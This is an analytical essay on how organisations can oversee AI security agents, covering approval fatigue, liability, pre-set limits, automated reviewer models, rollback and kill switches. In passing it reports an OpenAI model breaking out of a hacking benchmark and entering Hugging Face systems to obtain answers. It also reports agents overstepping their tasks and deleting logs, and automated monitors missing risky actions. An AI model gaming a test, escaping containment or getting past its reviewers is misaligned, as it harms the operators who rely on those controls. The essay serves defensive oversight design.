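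These cases were about what people hid or said, so an analyst who makes an honest mistake about a backup tool is in a very different position. A closer parallel would be a company that tells customers or investors that experts review every containment, while its managers know that one analyst clicks through 200 requests a night.

Employees also have some protection against claims by their own employers. Under Dutch law, for example, an employee who causes damage at work is generally liable to the employer only if they acted intentionally or with conscious recklessness. An analyst who knowingly approves requests without reading them comes closer to that standard than one who misjudges a single request, but the employer would have a weak claim if it had ordered the analyst to clear the queue.

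Companies can also sue the vendor. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and is suing CrowdStrike for more than $500 million in losses. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case proceed, including claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, but did not decide whether Delta's allegations were true. The trespass claim directly concerns approval, since Delta says it had not authorised the update to its computers. CrowdStrike argues that its contract limits any damages to a small fraction of the sum Delta seeks.

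The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of private data because of a defect can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects in updates under their control.

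The directive would not help the warehouse, because it does not cover a business's lost income or damage to property used only for work. It could help a hospital patient who was harmed because a defective agent locked nurses out of medical records. A hospital analyst's approval of the action would not reduce what the vendor owed the patient, but the vendor might try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

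### Official guidance on agents

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that can disable an administrator's account. But the agencies also give advice on higher-risk actions, presumably because they expect organisations to use agents for them anyway.

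Agents should not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval. The agencies suggest requiring approval for steps where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should also require human approval. In one of the agencies' scenarios, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because it has permission to write to the files.

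Organisations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. This would distinguish between the three actions at 2 a.m. better than a single rule for everything the agent proposes. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents as well as human approval. But if those agents all run on the same model, they may all mistake the same backup tool for ransomware.

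The agencies also tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but leave open who should bear it, so a company could follow this advice by naming the night analyst. The Australian Government standard for its own agencies has a similar weakness, because it doesn't require the person accountable for an agent's decisions to have the power to restrict the agent. It requires government agencies to make a human accountable for those decisions, and suggests that this person should remain accountable even when an agent decides autonomously over several steps.

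Australia repeated parts of the joint advice in July, after an OpenAI test went wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes how OpenAI's models, while attempting a hacking benchmark, exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the answers. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. The agency told organisations to ensure that people can review, audit and, where necessary, reverse an agent's actions. This advice is sensible, but some actions, such as wiping a laptop, cannot be reversed, so organisations have to prevent those mistakes.

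Private companies have no legal duty to follow either the joint guidance or the Australian standard. The joint guidance carries a disclaimer that it is general material, not legal advice, but it could still matter in court. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care might ask why it ignored the published advice of six government agencies. The Australian standard is worded more strictly, with things agencies "must" do, but it is addressed only to government agencies.

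### The argument against requiring a human

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies on how officials should oversee software. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that an official can overrule it, and some demand that the oversight be meaningful. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed software look acceptable. An agency criticized for its software can reply that a person makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

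IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint from the researcher Johannes Walter: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Bono's trial and Anthropic's study of permission prompts support Green's first objection fairly well. The second objection is plausible but harder to test. Green's survey examined the content of policies, so it can't show how many agencies bought software that they would have rejected without a human reviewer. It also covered governments, which use algorithms to make decisions about citizens. A company that buys a containment agent suffers more of the harm from the agent's mistakes, so it has more reason to care whether the approver catches them.

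Abolishing the requirement would also have drawbacks. Uber's drivers won because the law restricted fully automated decisions, which forced Uber to show what its reviewers had done. Without that rule, the company could have let the software close accounts and would not have had to give the drivers that explanation. An analyst who asks for fewer requests to review or more time can also cite the duty to give overseers authority and support. Even weak review catches some mistakes, as it did in Bono's trial.

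Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public should then be able to review the case before the agency goes ahead. A company has no public to consult about its SOC, but it could adopt the other two requirements. For example, it could plant bad blocking rules to test whether analysts catch them before relying on those analysts to catch real ones.

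If the analysts rejected only one bad rule in ten, the directors would have to decide whether the agent was safe enough to use with almost no help from the analysts. Article 14 comes closest to requiring such a test because it requires effective oversight, but it sets no minimum number of errors that overseers must catch.

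## Setting limits in advance instead of approving each action

A company that finds its analysts miss most bad proposals at night can use pre-authorised limits to move the human decision to the working day. A named person sets these limits before any attack, and a machine may act within them without asking. That person decides about a whole class of actions at once, instead of about one action at 2 a.m.

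### Inside and outside the limits

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, places an action inside these limits only if staff can undo it on a timescale the organisation can tolerate. Actions inside the limits run at once, and staff audit a sample afterwards. Actions outside the limits wait for approval, and the machine may not take any that can't wait.

Reversibility matters most in this scheme. The person who sets the limits also considers how much harm a mistake would do, whether a competent reviewer would have enough time, whether something other than the acting model can check the result, and whether an attacker could shape the information the agent relies on. For example, Ghanem would let software block a suspicious network address if the block expires automatically. Software could also isolate a computer the business depends on, but only if the company has tested an automatic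 way to restore it. Otherwise, a person has to approve each isolation.

The person who sets the limits also answers for the results, so responsibility falls on someone with the power to restrict the agent. That person should not belong to the team that builds or runs the models.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, borrow their version from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under listed conditions. They write the limits as a set of permitted combinations:

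*limits* ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

Here *A* is the kind of computer or account, *T* the time, *D* the sensitivity of the data and *P* the response. Because the set contains whole combinations, an agent cannot combine parts of separate permissions. For example, an agent allowed to isolate laptops on ordinary nights and to send alerts during maintenance is not therefore allowed to isolate laptops during maintenance.

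Ordinary software can enforce such limits. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a design in which a program checks each proposed action against fixed rules before the action runs. The program blocks the action if the agent's permission is no longer active, the action is not on the agent's list of allowed actions, or no rule covers it.

### Limits for the three actions at 2 a.m.

Suppose the head of security at the company with 40,000 computers has signed these limits:

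| | (a) Isolate a computer | (b) Disable an account | (c) Send a blocking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Office laptops whose owners are not on call | Staff accounts without administrator rights that no program uses | A test group of 300 computers from all departments |
| Quantity | Five a night | Two a night | One rule at a time |
| Duration | One hour | One hour | One hour |
| Conditions | Two signs of an attack and no planned work on the computer | Two signs of an attack and a login from an unknown device | The rule has run on a spare computer without a crash |
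| Outside the limits | Waits for the analyst | Waits for the analyst, but the agent may end the current login session | Waits for the analyst and an engineer |

On the night the backup tool is installed, the agent counts the rapid rewriting of files and the administrator's login as two signs of an attack. The installation isn't on the calendar, so the agent wrongly isolates the laptop for up to an hour. The administrator's account is off limits, so the agent can only end the session on the laptop and ask the analyst about the rest. The warehouse system, which uses the same account, keeps working.

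The blocking rule reaches 300 computers instead of 40,000. If it disables one computer in a hundred, a technician has to repair about three by hand instead of 400. The size of the test group matters because such a fault would have only an 18% chance of appearing among 20 randomly chosen computers, but a 95% chance among 300.

The one-hour limit protects against unnoticed mistakes, since the laptop reconnects even if the analyst never looks at it. But if the suspicion was right, it also reconnects an infected laptop. The software should therefore alert the analyst before the hour is up, and the head of security has to decide whether it is worse to leave a clean laptop disconnected or to reconnect an infected one.

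*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. An agent may act alone only if someone can undo the action in under five minutes, by a method chosen beforehand. The rule limits how long the reversal takes, but not how long it takes someone to notice that the action needs to be reversed.

Some designs calculate a score instead of listing targets. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which concerns software failures and not attacks, uses

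*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

where *B* is how much the action affects, *B*max is the largest such figure among the actions under consideration, and *r* is how easily staff can reverse this type of action, from 0 to 1. An action runs automatically if *RC* is at least 0.6.

Suppose disabling the administrator's account would affect 200 computers and has an *r* of 0.1. If no other proposal would affect more computers, *RC* is 0.1 and a person decides. If the agent also proposes the blocking rule for 40,000 computers, *RC* for the account rises above 0.99 and the agent disables the account without asking. A fixed ceiling prevents one drastic proposal from making the others look safe. The network system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) has such a ceiling, and also checks whether other work in progress would make the effects worse.

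### Cases the author of the rule did not foresee

Suppose someone borrowed a sales laptop that afternoon to run the warehouse's label printer because its usual computer was unavailable. The asset list still describes the machine as a sales laptop, and its owner is not on call, so the limits allow the agent to isolate it. The agent does, and the warehouse can't ship anything for an hour. An analyst who had heard about the printer would have rejected the isolation.

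Kang and colleagues describe two larger hypothetical cases of this kind. In one, an agent detects software renaming files in bulk on an important server and isolates the server, which takes down a service that customers use. The renaming was part of an approved migration. Nobody had authorised the agent to isolate servers during migrations, but it had no way to detect that one was under way. Kang and colleagues would limit the agent to proposing actions whenever it lacks current information about planned changes.

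In their other case, maintenance makes a server's clock drift. Many login codes are valid only briefly, so the drift causes a burst of failed logins. An agent mistakes the failures for an attack and revokes credentials across the whole organisation.

A condition in a rule protects only against problems its author thought of, and few people would think of clock drift. A cap of two accounts a night would have limited the damage whatever the cause, so limits on quantity and duration are more dependable than a long list of exceptions. A simulation can also help with cases that no rule mentions. Vallabhaneni and colleagues use one that is meant to stop their system from isolating the only working DNS server.

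Fixed rules can also block actions that people wanted. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 test runs in which its monitoring raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in ordinary prose, but the list of permitted recipients did not account for this. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that people who meet too many wrongful refusals may switch off the check or grant broader permissions.

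### Automated checks in place of routine approvals

Many actions are too varied for a fixed rule to cover and too frequent for a person to review each one. Some companies now use a second AI model to decide whether to allow them.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an area where it can read and edit files with little access to anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of its use within OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would have interrupted a person, but a separate reviewing agent handled them instead. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

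The reviewing agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user still has to approve each application before Codex operates it on their computer.

Anthropic's check for Claude Code compares an action with a list of blocked types, then with exceptions, and finally with what the user authorised. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, so a slower second stage re-examines whatever it flags. Anthropic reports that the second stage removes most wrongful blocks but raises the share of real overstepping actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to a person, and if no person is available, the process ends. The check should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take one has to run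 it personally or leave this mode.

### Why the check should be independent

Letting an agent approve its own actions would add no safeguard, because whatever led it to propose an action would also lead it to approve it. Trębacz and colleagues also say that training rewards the main agent for finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewing agent, by contrast, only has to decide whether the action should run.

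Anthropic also withholds the agent's own explanations from the check, so that a persuasive justification can't influence the result. The drawback is that if the agent cancels a job by its number, the check can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

A separate model may still make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong action on 10% of alerts, and the check would miss a wrong action on 10% of alerts. If their mistakes are unrelated, a wrong action runs on 1% of alerts. But suppose both go wrong only on backups, which make up 20% of alerts, and each fails on half of them. Both averages are still 10%, yet a wrong action now runs on 5% of alerts (20% × 50% × 50%). Ghanem writes this as

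*P*(escape) = *E*[*b*] × *E*[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where *b* and *t* are the chances that the agent and the check fail on a given alert. In the example, the covariance adds four percentage points to the 1%.

Models with similar training data probably share such weaknesses, even if they come from different companies. Ghanem therefore wants companies to measure the overlap, and to measure it again whenever either model changes. A fixed cap of five laptops avoids this problem because enforcing it requires no judgement about backups.

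### Misses and who answers for them

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A security check could similarly treat "deal with the infected laptop" as permission to wipe it.

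Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode's check missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the risky changes were made through file edits, which the check did not examine. Everyday requests are usually clearer, so the ordinary miss rate should be much lower, but a hurried instruction during an attack may well be ambiguous.

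When a check misses something, the analyst on shift can't reasonably be blamed, because they never saw the request. It is more reasonable to blame the person who replaced approval with the check. If that person knew that about one in six overstepping actions gets through, a miss is a foreseeable result of that decision. Both vendors have published warnings. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer offers no guarantees and that testers misled it.

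The vendor keeps more of the responsibility if the customer never chose the check. Anthropic, for example, promised to email the administrators of large organisations before making its check the default for them. An administrator who ignores that email has in a sense made a decision, but a poorly informed one.

### An experiment with rules that users wrote

A study from August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared advance rules with approval at the time of action. Its 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

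One group approved or rejected every action. For another group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. The last group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Group | Participants | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Time spent deciding |
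|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the group with advance rules and the group with the model was less certain, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved compared with approving every action could also be due to chance.

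Participants were first assigned at random, but Yan, who ran the study, later recruited extra people for the group that had only advance rules, so the study was not fully randomised. Among the 94 usable participants from the randomised stage, that group and the group that approved everything differed by 25 points, though only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

Advance rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision until the action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions came back as requests, and participants approved 133 of these. Only 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and "never" rules blocked the other 31. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants therefore approved about 90% at the time of the request.

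People who set rules in advance approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Even counting the actions that rules blocked, 60% of overreach in the advance-rules group went ahead, so the gap can't be explained by cautious people choosing "never" and seeing fewer requests. People who had written rules may have felt protected and looked less closely, but the study did not test this.

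A "never" rule would have worked well for private information, because neither of the two actions in that category was necessary. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, and their choice produced 20 of the 31 automatic blocks. The other 11 blocks were in other categories, and all of them stopped necessary actions.

The experiment's clearest lesson for a SOC is that "ask the analyst" sets no limit. A head of security who writes it next to most actions has in effect brought back the approval step, and may feel more secure than before. Participants in all three groups reported similarly high control. The experiment is weaker evidence about limits like those in the table for 2 a.m., because its rules had no targets, quantities or durations. Its participants also had little experience of such decisions and nothing real to lose.

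### Judging each action or deciding beforehand

The argument for approving each action is that only someone present at the time knows the current circumstances. For example, a rule written months earlier would not include a notice from last week about a backup tool.

The case for setting limits in advance is that people think better when they have no queue or attacker to worry about. The head of security can spend an afternoon on one limit, ask engineers what depends on an account and test the result. In the experiment, there were 56 requests for actions that participants had said beforehand the assistant should never take, but for which their rule was "ask". They approved 24 of these requests. Some participants may have had a good reason by then, though all of these actions went beyond the task.

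Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, auditing a sample of those within limits catches more errors than approving every one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the study of 1,053 testers and the simulated decline in reviewers' attention. An audit finds an error only after the action has run, so even if the prediction is right, it supports limits only for actions that staff can still undo.

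IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, combines the two approaches. It recommends that organisations restrict an agent's tools and access at the outset, keep human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether that approval still works. In the 2 a.m. example, this would let the agent isolate the laptop while a person decided about the administrator's account.

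This combination is sensible, but it does not stop the limits from growing. After a quiet month, the head of security might raise the cap from five laptops to ten, then include staff on call, then add a second agent with its own cap. Each change can be reasonable by itself, but together they may give the agents the power to disrupt a whole department.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval. Almost all of these users had a rule broad enough to permit practically any command, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic's automated check now suspends such broad rules while it is running.

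*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) predicts that agents will gain authority through many narrow sets of limits instead of one general permission. A narrow set is easier to test, but a company with 60 of them will struggle to see what they allow in total.

### Renewal and expiry dates

A permission with an expiry date lapses unless a named person renews it, so it does not last indefinitely if people forget about it.

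Many systems make it hard for users to withdraw a permission even when they want to. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. They also tried five commercial agents, and in one of them, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, they could not find a way within the app to withdraw an existing session's access to a folder.

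The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes how an old permission becomes dangerous. In its example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on it. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments. The agencies also warn against software that checks a permission once at start-up and keeps relying on the result. For an expiry date to work, the software has to check the current permission before every action.

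The head of security can also rubber-stamp renewals. A considered decision is more likely if they see how often the agent used the permission, how many of its actions staff reversed, how long the reversals took, and what has changed in the company since the last approval. Such a review would include the borrowed laptop, and might lead to the warehouse getting a spare computer.

Some events should trigger a review before its scheduled date. Kang and colleagues suspend an agent's authority if staff rehearse a reversal and it fails or takes too long. The suspension lasts until a new test succeeds. Changing the model behind the agent is also a good reason for an early review, since the old test results may no longer apply.

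Reviewing the limits is manageable. If 30 limits are reviewed every three months, at half an hour each, the reviews take 60 hours a year, compared with about 240 hours for an analyst who spends two minutes on each of 20 approval requests a night. However, a permission that lapses on a Friday evening could leave the agent unable to isolate anything during a weekend attack. The software should warn the head of security well before a permission expires, and if it does expire, requests should go to the analyst instead of being refused.

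## Keeping people able to stop and undo automated actions

An agent will sometimes do the wrong thing even when its permissions are sensible and up to date. Staff then have to stop it and undo what it has done before the harm becomes intolerable. Some safeguards do part of this automatically, while others depend on people who know they are allowed to intervene and have practised doing so.

### Stages, timers and caps

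In a staged release, software sends a change to a small group of computers and continues only if they keep working. The blocking rule in the 2 a.m. example might go to 300 computers, then 4,000, then the rest. If too many computers in a group stop reporting, the software halts the release without waiting for anyone to notice.

The halt works only if the test group has run the rule. At 2 a.m. most office computers are off. If only 30 of the 300 are on, the chance of seeing a fault that affects one computer in a hundred falls from 95% to 26%. The software should therefore count the computers that have run the rule, and may have to wait until morning for enough of them. Ransomware can't encrypt a computer that is off, which limits the harm from waiting, but servers that run all night stay exposed.

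An automatic halt also responds only to the problems it checks for. If the rule leaves every computer running but blocks the warehouse's label software, the release will continue unless someone has added a check that labels still print.

After its outages in 2025, Cloudflare built a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and automatically reverses bad ones. Cloudflare expects that a faulty file like the one in November 2025 would now affect only a small percentage of traffic, but it doesn't report how many bad changes the system has caught. Work on safeguards can also cause failures. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage in February 2026 to a change that staff made to replace a risky manual process for removing customers' address ranges with an automated one.

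Under the company's limits, each isolation or block already ends after an hour. The timer should run on the computer or firewall that enforces the isolation or block, because a central server may be unable to reach that device later. Renewal should also require new evidence or a person's decision, because an agent could otherwise make a block permanent by renewing it every hour.

Network engineers use a stricter kind of timer. Some routers apply a change provisionally and restore the old settings unless the engineer confirms the change within a few minutes, so the router undoes a change that cuts off the engineer's own connection. But the engineer may confirm a change while other people are still cut off. If the agent confirms its own changes, the confirmation shows only that the agent can still reach the router.

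A cap limits how many computers one agent or account can affect in a given time. In March 2026 attackers used Microsoft Intune, a tool for managing company devices, against the medical technology company Stryker. According to a BleepingComputer story reposted by Fixed Intel, they wiped nearly 80,000 devices through a newly created administrator account. With a cap of 50 wipes an hour, this would have taken more than two months. But the attackers had the most powerful type of administrator account, so the cap would have helped only if that account could not raise it.

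Caps limit the number of machines disconnected regardless of their importance, so the company's only DNS server counts the same as a sales laptop. They also slow the response to a real outbreak. If 200 laptops are infected and the cap is five, the analyst needs a quick way to allow a fixed number of extra disconnections.

### Saved copies that erase later work

Restoring a saved copy can destroy what people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this on text files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. They compared three ways to undo the agent's edit:

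- Restoring the whole saved copy erased the other person's work in all eight tests.
- Restoring the copy only if nobody had changed the file since preserved that work in all eight, but left the agent's edit in place.
- Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in the four tests where the changes were in different paragraphs. In the four where both changes were on the same line, the software left the file as it was.

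They found the same problem in a small database. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would have counted this as a success.

In a SOC, restoring the user directory at 5 a.m. from a 2 a.m. copy would re-enable the administrator's account. It would also undo every password change staff made in those three hours, perhaps including one made to lock out an attacker. Reversing only the agent's change is safer, but staff need a record of exactly what the agent altered.

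Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. They sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and recommend that agents ask before every change to access or availability. Under that rule, an agent could not isolate even a sales laptop without asking. The limits the head of security signed are looser because they depend on how long a reversal takes.

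People may also disagree about which class an action belongs in. When one of the researchers rated 148 tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the project's draft labels, and 67 were more severe. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, since cancelling a command doesn't remove data that someone has already copied.

Few studies of agents address how to undo an agent's mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back decisions in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

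### A way back in

Staff can't use a saved copy if they can't log in. They need a recovery route that the agent has no permission to change and that doesn't depend on the systems it can disable. For the company in the example, this could be two emergency accounts that the agent can't access or change, with their passwords kept in a safe, and a printed list of phone numbers.

Before its outages, Cloudflare let only a handful of people use its emergency routes, and those routes gave access to few tools. It has since built backup routes for 18 key services and held a drill in April 2026 with more than 200 staff. It has not published how quickly staff regained access.

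An emergency account is also valuable to an attacker, because it can undo containment. Any use of it should alert several people at once, through a channel that doesn't run on the company's network.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 even though it had a staged release, limits and people watching. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

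Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012 staff installed new code, a few servers at a time, for a trading programme that would start on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 staff moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and they never retested Power Peg. The staged release did not reveal any of this, presumably because no orders used the setting until the programme began.

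When the market opened on 1 August, the missed server kept sending orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute.

Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but staff did not usually read such messages. Senior staff then saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where each trade came from.

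Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect from the market, so staff looked for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. The same fault then appeared on those servers.

A US rule on market access already required brokers to have controls against such errors. It includes:

- automatic checks that block erroneous or duplicate orders before they reach the market;
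- credit and capital limits set in advance, including a total for the whole firm;
- a written description of the controls and a review at least once a year;
- an annual certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply.

Even a chief executive's sign-off can be an empty formality. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Its chief executive had signed the certificate five months before the failure. The certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and the chief executive did not notice the drafting error. Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

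A SOC could copy most of these controls. It could set a combined cap for all its agents and enforce it at the last point before commands leave the system. A second engineer could check that every server had received a change. The SOC could also decide in advance when staff must disconnect the agent, even if they don't yet know what is wrong.

The comparison has limits. A broker can measure its exposure in dollars, while a SOC has no single unit for comparing a disabled account with a crashed server. When a broker stops trading, it mostly stops the harm, but a SOC that stops its agent during an attack may let the attacker continue. Knight's software also followed fixed instructions, so its error was easier to reproduce than an agent's might be. And we can't tell from one failure how many others the rule has prevented.

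### Who may stop the agent

An analyst on the night shift should be able to halt the agent without asking a manager. The company should also promise not to penalise a halt made in good faith that turns out to have been unnecessary. Otherwise an analyst who is unsure will wait for more evidence while the agent keeps acting.

A written rule for when to halt the agent makes the decision easier. For example, the rule could require the analyst to halt the agent if 20 computers go offline within ten minutes of one of its actions and nobody can explain why. Software can enforce the same rule in case the analyst is away from the screen. Restarting the agent should require someone else, since the analyst may be under pressure to get the queue moving again.

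Staff also need to know what a halt does. It should prevent new actions and cancel pending ones, but leave existing isolations in place until someone has reviewed them. Releasing every isolated computer at once would reconnect infected computers along with healthy ones.

There is little direct evidence that a promise of no penalty makes analysts intervene sooner. The argument for the promise is based on incentives, and a company could test it by counting halts in drills before and after making the promise.

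### Two people for irreversible actions

A week after the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. In Microsoft Intune, administrators cannot approve their own requests, even if they have the most powerful accounts. The requester can add a written reason. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* explains that the approver can add notes, and that the requester must then confirm before Intune makes the change.

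This arrangement checks that two accounts took part, which is weaker than checking that two people did. An attacker who can create administrator accounts could also create an approver account. Microsoft's advice, quoted in TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, therefore includes requiring the same approval for changes to administrators' roles.

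The list of protected actions can also be incomplete. On a Microsoft (2026) forum, an administrator complained that a bulk reset could do as much damage as a bulk wipe but was not covered. Approvers also got no notification, so whoever wanted a device wiped had to contact them. Microsoft replied that it was looking into notifications. The delay in reaching an approver at 2 a.m. could tempt a company to turn off the approval requirement.

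A second approver adds less than one might expect if both are inattentive. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two such testers judging independently would stop about 25% (1 − 0.864²). If the second assumes a colleague's approval means the check is done, the figure could stay close to 13.6%. The second approver should therefore review the evidence before seeing the first approver's decision.

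None of these sources measures how many harmful actions two-person approval prevents. Two-person approval is slow and takes up two people's time, so it makes most sense for rare actions that nobody can undo, such as wiping a laptop.

### Workload, practice and records

The best evidence for limiting approvers' workload comes from airports. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which baggage screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Airports often move screeners to another task after about 20 minutes. Approving containments is a different task, so a SOC would have to find its own limit by measuring how many mistakes analysts catch at different points in a shift.

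A limit also needs a rule for requests that exceed it. If the analyst may handle 15 an hour, the 16th should go to an on-call colleague or wait under a temporary restriction. Approving it automatically would let an attacker or a malfunctioning agent get past the approval step by sending many requests.

An agent could be allowed to change a file without asking if software had saved the old version. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless sessions of an AI agent, this rule would have removed only one of 1,904 approval requests. Those sessions contained few file changes that qualified, and a SOC's agent would do different work, so its results could differ.

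Analysts should also regularly work without the agent. Once a month, a shift could investigate and contain a practice attack by hand, and at least one of these drills should take place with the main login system unavailable. The medical studies of lost skill disagree, so it isn't clear how often analysts need this practice. The drills would at least show who no longer knows how to disconnect a server.

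Finally, each action needs a record that links it to a person. For the sales laptop, the record would show the time, the evidence, the agent's version, the limit that allowed the isolation, and who signed that limit and when. Knight's staff lacked such a link when they couldn't tell which system had filled the account.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests giving each action an identifier that the people affected can use to challenge it, and naming who reviews the challenge. The laptop's owner could see a message with a reference number and a phone number, so they can complain without needing access to the agent's console. This would also help the SOC notice the mistake sooner.

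### What a 97% approval rate shows

Managers may try to judge approvers by how often they say yes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and three approvers each reject 30:

| Approver | Harmful requests rejected | Legitimate requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything correctly | 30 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 97% |
| Rejects at random | About 1 of 30 | About 29 of 970 | 97% |
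| Rejects only what might annoy a senior manager | 0 of 30 | 30 of 970 | 97% |

All three have the approval rate that Anthropic reports for its customers' permission prompts, but only one controls anything. A lower rate wouldn't prove control either, since someone who rejects half of all requests at random still lets half of the harmful ones through. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that tests of oversight should measure what people detect, how well and how quickly they intervene, their mental load, and whether recovery succeeds.

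### Planting harmful requests

Airports measure how well screeners detect threats by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they spot a threat, and the system immediately shows whether the image was planted. The planted images also make screeners see threats more often, which should help them stay alert.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to pass the covert tests. However, screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so finding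 90% of planted images doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

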